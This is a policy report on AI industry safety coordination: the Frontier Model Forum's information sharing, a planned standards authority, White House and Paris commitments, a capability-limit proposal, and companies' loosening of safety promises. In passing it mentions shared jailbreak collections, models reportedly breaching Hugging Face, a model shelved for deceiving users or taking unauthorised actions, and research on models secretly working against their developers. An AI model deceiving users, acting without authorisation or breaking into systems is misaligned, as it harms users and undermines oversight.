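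AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect established companies from new rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also wary of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao likewise call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

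Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the public and also help today's leaders keep their lead, even if the companies are sincere. Newcomers outside the agreement might also overtake its members, which is Olson's problem of the rival that stays out and expands.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), antitrust specialists considered how the law should treat agreements among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption and wanted clearer guidance instead. One noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Several suggested that the Justice Department issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would reduce the risk of a federal case but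 would not stop a customer from suing.

The experts disagreed about how much existing law allows. Some thought courts could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Another argued that the Professional Engineers ruling may prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies already have several lawful ways to work together, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

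In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their antitrust guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. A company planning a joint safety rule must now rely more on court decisions, many of which concern products and industries very different from AI.

One of the Chamber's experts preferred that government set rules for frontier AI in advance. A law requiring every company to pass a test before releasing a model would do much of what a voluntary agreement is meant to do. The companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another, and a competitor could not escape the rule by declining to join.

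## What the frontier AI bodies require of their members

The leading AI companies have made promises to one another, to the White House and to the French president, but Congress has not passed a law requiring every company to test a frontier model before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum has existed since 2023, and three of its members are now planning a standards authority. Two overlapping groups of companies signed joint safety declarations in autumn 2026, and OpenAI then proposed that companies agree to limit AI capabilities.

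### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum less than a week after the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement top tech companies form AI partnership*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said companies creating AI have a responsibility to keep it safe, secure and under human control. The timing suggests the founders also had the government in mind.

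Amazon and Meta have since joined the Frontier Model Forum, bringing it to six members. To qualify, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company whose best model is six months behind the leaders' could still be eligible.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant must have published guidelines and a safety review that could delay a launch. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, show that it supports outside evaluations and independent research, and promise to attend workshops and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum's membership page mentions no later check on whether members still meet these criteria, and no fine, suspension or expulsion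 for those that don't.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax filing, which the website Siviq republishes. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six company representatives on the board, of whom four work in policy or public affairs and none is a chief executive. At INPO, by contrast, a utility's chief executive hears the result of each inspection in person. The Forum promised a global advisory board on an earlier version of its website, but the current version doesn't mention one.

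The Forum is small. Between July 2023 and June 2024 it charged $2 million in dues and spent about $1 million, a fifth of that on legal fees. Its revenue reached $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Those totals would match equal dues of $500,000 from four members and later six, but the Forum doesn't publish what each company pays.

Much of the Forum's work is research and guidance. In late 2023, its founders and several philanthropists created a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test. Askell and colleagues recommended this kind of joint research because it lowers the cost of being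 careful.

The guidance is less demanding than a binding rule would be. In May 2025, for example, the Forum described an emerging consensus on a biological safety threshold, the point at which a model "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A company whose model reaches the threshold still decides what to do. Members had similar freedom under the chemical industry's distribution code, whose measures were to be "appropriate to the risk level".

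### What members share with one another

The Forum's most concrete commitment is an agreement that its members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes all three. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Kind of information | What it covers | What a company might tell the others |
|---|---|---|
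| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards or corrupt its training | A form of words makes a model answer questions it should refuse |
| Threats | Attempts to steal or tamper with models | A criminal group is sending false job offers to engineers |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A new model can plan a cyberattack without help |

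The agreement limits what the six members may do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. A company that learns of a flaw in a rival's model may test its own model for the same flaw and repair it, but may not use the information to win the rival's customers. That restriction should make companies more willing to share, although a company may struggle to prove that a rival's sales team has broken it.

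Sharing a vulnerability, like sharing a hash in GIFCT, does a company little harm. Its own customers are no worse off if the other five companies repair the same flaw. But a warning about a dangerous ability can reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually makes teams less careful. Members therefore have the most reason to withhold these warnings, which may also be the most important ones to share.

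In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

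These reports give no example of a company warning the others about a dangerous new ability. Such warnings may have happened, since the update refers to all three kinds of information, but its examples are mainly about ways to attack or protect models.

Outsiders also can't tell how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or what anyone changed as a result. Some secrecy is sensible because a published jailbreak would help attackers, but the number of warnings from each member would help them much less. GIFCT at least publishes the total number of hashes in its database, and the Cyber Threat Alliance requires every member to contribute a minimum amount. The Forum has not described a minimum. A member could take the others' information and offer little in return, although the other five would probably notice in such a small group.

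The Forum wants to extend the arrangement, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring what to share with governments. It also recommends that sharing a warning should not automatically trigger a duty to report an incident to a regulator, because companies would then share less. INPO relies on confidentiality for the same reason, but it must make sure the NRC hears about breaches of federal rules. The Forum's advice would protect candour, but a regulator would not be sure to hear about breaches unless a separate law required companies to report serious incidents. The Forum treats reporting to governments as a separate mechanism that should exist alongside voluntary sharing.

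### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. It would be modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and set up instead of a new federal agency. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a similar body, and that its effectiveness would depend on its design.

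Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. By late September the companies had decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

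The Chinese-language report 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) gives the fullest account of its proposed tasks. The authority would:

- support safety testing by outsiders before a company releases a model;
- write rules for reporting incidents;
- turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific standards;
- decide what qualifications auditors of models and laboratories need.

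The working group was also discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does this now. An industry body might have more money and engineers, but the companies whose models it tested would fund it. If the body only set standards for independent testers, it would have less direct influence over the result, though a company might still choose the most lenient tester.

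The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming the authority's chief executive. Krishnan was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and, before that, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appointing him could give the authority influence in Washington, but not legal power over a company that ignored it.

How the authority would enforce its standards remains unsettled. Unless a law made membership compulsory, as it is for brokers, an AI company that failed a test could leave the authority and release its model anyway. The authority would have more influence if insurers or large customers refused to deal with companies that lacked its approval, as browsers reject certificates from issuers they don't trust. But it would then also face more legal risk under competition law, which can apply to groups that exclude rivals.

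Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta might fear a rulebook written by three competitors, or simply want fewer rules. Either way, a standard for delaying releases would be harder to sustain if Meta could launch during the delay. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates has also objected, but by arguing that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

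### The commitment at the White House

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits.

Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. The staff who oversee the models should have enough power to stop the models from hacking into computer systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the company's controls.

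A board committee that receives regular reports could learn of problems sooner than the directors did at Peach Bottom. INPO wrote to those directors more than three years after it first warned the chief executive. At an AI company, though, employees would write the reports, and they may leave out what managers prefer not to hear.

The outside audits are meant to correct this, and they make the commitment stronger on paper than the Forum's entry criteria. Their effect will depend on what auditors may inspect and whether anyone has to act on the findings. In the chemical industry, audits that certified companies' management systems produced no discernible improvement in accidents or emissions. Running dangerous-capability tests on a new model would be a different job from confirming that a company has a procedure for running them.

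The White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The commitment followed a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the breach. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months earlier. OpenAI belonged to the Forum throughout, and the Forum's membership criteria include no procedure for investigating a member after such an event.

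The companies presented the commitment as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing they would ever do, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said ways to address the risks were still under discussion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. If Huang is right, companies will keep the commitment because it suits them, and we will learn little from that about how it would fare under competitive pressure.

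Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thinks the conflict is real and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. Londono considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

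Trump opposed new federal legislation at the time, and Congress was deadlocked. If companies make promises to ward off a law, as argued earlier, they had little reason to accept expensive ones. The White House could still embarrass a company that refused to sign. That may be enough to get a company to sign, but it gives the company less reason to hold back a profitable model a year later.

### The Paris Call

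Ten AI companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promise testing by outsiders and mechanisms for shutting models down. Macron said those present had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings when a serious incident occurs, and more responsibility for developers. Public evaluation would go further than the Forum's private exchange, because outsiders could compare companies' results.

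The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so a company can let outsiders test its model, learn that it is dangerous and still decide that the danger is acceptable. A competitor could decide the opposite after an identical test. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks teeth.

Supporters can reply that governments and companies need to agree on how to measure a risk before they can limit it. LawZero, the safety organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is among the research groups that back the declaration. Smaller developers such as Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI also signed, which is useful because the Forum includes none of them. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

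### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

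Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is lower for better models. To calculate it, a tester records the probability the model gave each word that actually came next, takes the geometric mean of those probabilities and divides 1 by the result. If the model gave two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

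Perplexity is a practical measure because it is a single number that a company can calculate while a model is still in training, before anyone has built a product around it. An agreement might, for example, forbid companies to train a model below a perplexity of 3 on a chosen set of texts until they have shown that certain safeguards work.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push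 companies towards more reinforcement learning, so models could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. A company close to the limit would want its model to predict the chosen texts badly, and making a model worse at a test is much easier than making it better. Kaplan's objections seem strong against using perplexity alone, but they leave room for combining it with tests of particular abilities, such as hacking.

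The rule for web certificates uses a better measure because it limits the expiry date itself, which browsers check. Perplexity is only a proxy for the ability people worry about, and outsiders could not check it without access to an unreleased model or the company's records.

Enforcing a capability limit also requires somebody to know how close each company is to it, a difficulty that ordinary safety tests avoid. If the companies publish those figures, each learns how close its rivals are and may cut its precautions in response. An independent inspector who kept the figures confidential would reduce this problem.

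Under the proposal, the leading companies would reach the limit first and have to wait while others caught up. OpenAI would be making a real sacrifice if it kept to the proposal, but a company behind the leaders would have a reason to sign early and leave once it caught up. It is still a proposal, and no company has yet had to stop at an agreed limit.

### Warning signs from other industries

The consortia in chemicals and social media had weaknesses that their membership lists did not show. In AI, the easiest weakness to check for is the absence of rival companies from a consortium, because the companies publish who has joined.

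| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the standards authority | White House commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |

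Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. Some absences matter less, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and the White House may not have invited every developer. But xAI belongs only to the arrangement with no announced enforcement, and no Chinese developer belongs to any of the four. A rule against launching early would leave those companies free to take the members' customers. Their absence does much less harm to the exchange of warnings, because it helps the six members even if nobody else joins.

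The Forum relies on self-reporting, which is a clear weakness. Applicants supply the evidence that they meet its criteria, and the only available accounts of information sharing are the Forum's own. The newer arrangements call for outside assessors, which is an improvement if the companies let them see enough. Nobody can judge whether they do until the first audits or test results appear.

No company is known to have been expelled from the Forum, and all four founders are still members. But the Forum does not regularly check its members and publish the results, so the six companies' continued membership is not evidence that they have been careful about safety since they joined.

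There is also little evidence on unpaid fees. The Forum's first tax filing shows that it was owed $500,000 at the end of June 2024, a quarter of that year's dues. Members often pay invoices a few weeks after receiving them, so this is not a sign that a company refused to pay, as X did at GIFCT. But the filing doesn't identify who owed the money, and it reports that no independent accountant had audited the accounts, so outsiders would have difficulty telling a late payment from a dispute.

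Exclusion of competitors may be the hardest sign to detect. The public learned of TikTok's failed attempt to join GIFCT from journalists, not from GIFCT's reports. The Forum lists the companies it has admitted, but we can't tell whether xAI or Mistral applied and failed or never wanted to join. A board of competitors oversees the Forum, so the board could have commercial reasons for keeping a company out as well as legitimate worries about sharing secrets with it.

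The standards authority could do more harm this way if customers came to depend on its approval. Its founders might write a test that suits their own models or is too expensive for small developers. A broker punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC, but an authority without government oversight would need someone other than the applicant's competitors to hear appeals.

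## Whether AI companies loosened their commitments as competition grew

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can weaken their own safety promises without breaking its rules. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Competition probably contributed, but in the same period federal politics turned against regulation, new laws took effect elsewhere, and at least one company found danger harder to measure than it had expected.

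### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the White House. They said they would test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognise AI-made content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Nine more companies later made similar promises.

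The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the promise gave no details about the tests or who would run them. A company can keep such a promise whatever its rivals do, because it has to do almost nothing extra.

Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists 16 original signatories, including the Forum's four founders, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Freshfields, another law firm, summarises the main promises. Each company would publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

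That last promise made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting them high or changing them later.

Several signatories never published a framework. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted 12 developers with frameworks in March 2025, though xAI's was still a draft (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 by October 2025, but only ten of them were among the 16 original signatories. The six missing companies included Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which the Future of Life Institute was still urging to publish frameworks in July 2026.

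### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 52 per cent in the first version of the paper and 54 per cent in a later one. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17 per cent.

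Public disclosures don't reliably show whether a company kept that promise, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The study also scored the companies only once, so it can't show whether they became more or less careful.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year, so its index is more useful for following changes. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares five companies' results in that edition with their results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025. Overall scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

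| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |

The top three companies' overall scores barely changed, and the institute had added two indicators and a new expert, which could easily account for differences that small. xAI's score fell too far to dismiss, although xAI also stopped answering the survey, so the experts had less information about it. Meta's score improved, which is hard to explain if competition was making every company less careful.

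Anthropic dropped its promise to pause between the two gradings, but the grade for its safety framework still rose. The institute praised the new framework's detail and its provision for outside audits, and urged Anthropic to restore the promise. A better grade doesn't mean a framework would do more to stop a dangerous release.

The institute is also a campaigning organisation. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with that policy. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims about themselves.

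### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 published frameworks judged a model's risk partly by comparing the model with models or tools already available from others. Such clauses can work very differently, as four of these frameworks show.

| Company | Date | What the company allowed itself to do | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024; replaced in February 2026 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection | Anthropic would add little to the total risk |
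| Google DeepMind | February 2025; narrowed in September 2025 | At first, make its adoption of safeguards depend on other companies' adoption; later, reduce security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones | Some measures do little good unless the whole industry takes them |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treat a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without it | None stated |
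| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Its own safeguards would do less to reduce the total risk |

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The much broader 2024 clause let it do so if a rival's weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, though Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

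OpenAI attached the strictest conditions. It wrote that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements", but that it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the rival.

That last condition slows a race to the bottom without stopping it. Suppose a company's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival launches with safeguards that rate 50. The company may then drop to 51. If the rival later cuts its safeguards to 30, the company may drop to 31. The company must stay more careful than its rival, but how far it may lower its safeguards depends on the least careful company in the industry.

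Meta's rule does not require an announcement. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could help terrorists build the same weapon. The terrorists could carry out the attack without Meta's model by using the rival's, so Meta's model would not count as critical. If the rival used the same rule, its model wouldn't count as critical either, because each company could cite the other's model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly how Meta applies its rule.

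The companies commonly argue that a safeguard achieves little once someone else offers the same ability without it. This is sometimes true, but Williams and colleagues show that it depends on several conditions. A terrorist must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The argument fails more clearly for accidents, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and causes one serious accident per million users each year, or ten in total. A company with 100 million users that dropped the same safeguard would add a hundred more.

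Small increases also compound. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, which each considers negligible, the total rises by 28 per cent.

No company appears to have used a competitor clause. OpenAI promised to announce any change it made under its clause and has not announced one. As far as its public record shows, Anthropic did not lower its safeguards in response to a rival before it replaced its clause. The evidence is weakest for Meta, because it could use its clause without outsiders noticing.

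A company may also have little reason to use such a clause openly, since rewriting the framework is less awkward. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a danger and then weakens its protection may find it harder to defend itself in court.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the time GovAI published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous levels of ability. PC Gamer quotes its central promise, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress got ahead of its safety work.

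On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will try to advance the second list but won't commit to following it alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but longer studies had not settled whether they were dangerous.
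- The political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to hold everyone to the same rules.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that protection against the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a TIME interview that Semafor quotes, a company executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

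But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had already put its third level of safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. It was therefore responding to competition it expected, not to customers it had lost.

The timing fits that reading. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). The company changed its promise as it approached the point where keeping it might have become burdensome. The drone makers' council did much the same when it amended its sixty-day rule, and in both cases nobody had technically broken a promise.

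*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A reasonable reply is that if a company can never revise an ambitious promise, it will make a modest one instead, and that critics should judge each revision by whether the new rules are better. That defence is stronger for the ambiguous thresholds than for the promise to pause, which was valuable because it applied when pausing would hurt the company.

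Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match those protections before going ahead. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. But these promises do not require it to wait in a close race against at least one rival without strong protections, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

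### What else companies dropped or added

The companies tightened some rules while loosening others.

| Company | Dropped or weakened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lengthened the interval between major tests from three months to six (2024); excluded more kinds of insider theft from a security standard (May 2025); dropped the promise to pause (2026) | Applied stricter safeguards to a model before it was sure the model needed them (May 2025); began regular risk reports and public safety goals (2026) |
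| OpenAI | Made tests for large-scale disinformation optional (April 2025) | Began publishing reports on its safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Weakened its commitment to pause | Extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company |
| Meta | Weakened its commitment to pause | Added detail on identifying risks and provisions on losing control of a model |
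| xAI | No clear change; its thresholds still don't determine whether it releases a model | Replaced its draft with a full framework (August 2025) |

Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's change on disinformation, and the Future of Life Institute is the source for most of the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta.

Most of the added commitments require a company to study or write about a danger, while the most important deleted ones are promises to hold a model back. A risk report takes up employees' time but doesn't lose customers, as holding back a model can. We would expect this pattern if competition were the cause, but a company that merely stopped fearing a new law would also start by dropping the promises that most hurt its business.

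The additions have had some effect. Anthropic promised to develop a method of finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards that would match all the outsiders in its reward programme. It finished almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines at length whether its models might secretly work against it. Anthropic's policy also requires outside experts to review such reports in some circumstances and to say publicly where they disagree. Their criticism could embarrass the company, but that is a weaker restraint than the old promise to pause.

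### Late and missing safety reports

When companies release a model, they usually publish a report on its dangers and test results, called a model card or system card. In 2025, three companies released major models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but published no model card until mid-April. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a separate report, saying that it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card about six weeks later, on 20 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives the same date for xAI's full framework.

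OpenAI's reply depends on which releases count as frontier, and Google's on which count as experimental. If a company decides this for itself, it can avoid publishing a report without changing its policy. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. Google's case was weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most capable model it had.

Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses. In 2024 it finished a set of tests three days late and then doubled the permitted interval, saying the old one had forced its staff to rush. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter testing is a more direct sign of competition than a rewritten policy, because its main benefit to a company is an earlier launch. But better tools can also shorten testing, so the number of days alone does not show that a company was less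 careful.

### When companies held models back

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom is a Reuters report from 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The company had planned to release the model in October. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI gave up a finished product while strong rivals were on sale, which probably hurt it commercially. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so the same decision may have been best for both safety and profit, as with the nuclear reactors that Hausman studied. A model that worked perfectly for customers but could also help terrorists would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

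On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would barely postpone dangerous capabilities.

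That estimate measures what the world gains, which can differ greatly from what Anthropic gives up. If rivals keep working, a six-week delay can hurt one company considerably while hardly slowing the field. The estimate therefore supports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company achieves little, though it paused anyway. Its sacrifice may also be modest, because it had released its strongest model only three weeks earlier.

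In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition pushes companies towards lower standards but argues that it can also raise them. He writes that when people who have accepted a job at Anthropic tell other companies they chose it for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But this kind of competition works best for practices that rivals can copy easily, and the companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than an unconditional promise to pause.

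Some delays were forced on companies. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused training after its models breached Hugging Face. That pause shows that a company can stop after an accident, but it doesn't show that the company would have stopped to prevent one.

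None of these decisions followed from a shared rule. They are evidence that individual companies sometimes resist competitive pressure, but they are little evidence of whether a consortium could make them do so.

### Competition or something else?

The timeline sets the main changes beside rivals' releases and changes in policy.

| Date | Safety commitments | A recent rival release | Law and politics |
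|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds its competitor clause | OpenAI's o1-preview | California's governor had just vetoed a strict AI safety bill |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend partly on others; Meta publishes its first framework | DeepSeek's R1 | President Trump had revoked federal AI safety requirements in January |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | No major change |
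| September 2025 | Google DeepMind narrows its clause | OpenAI's GPT-5 | EU duties for general-purpose models had begun in August |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Google's Gemini 3 | California's law on frontier AI had taken effect in January |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Fable 5 | The EU had gained the power to fine developers in August |
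| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses releases and delays training | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Democrats had won both houses of Congress |

The third column is weak evidence that competition influenced these changes. Leading companies release models so often that almost any policy change will follow a rival's launch, so the column would look much the same even if competition had mattered less.

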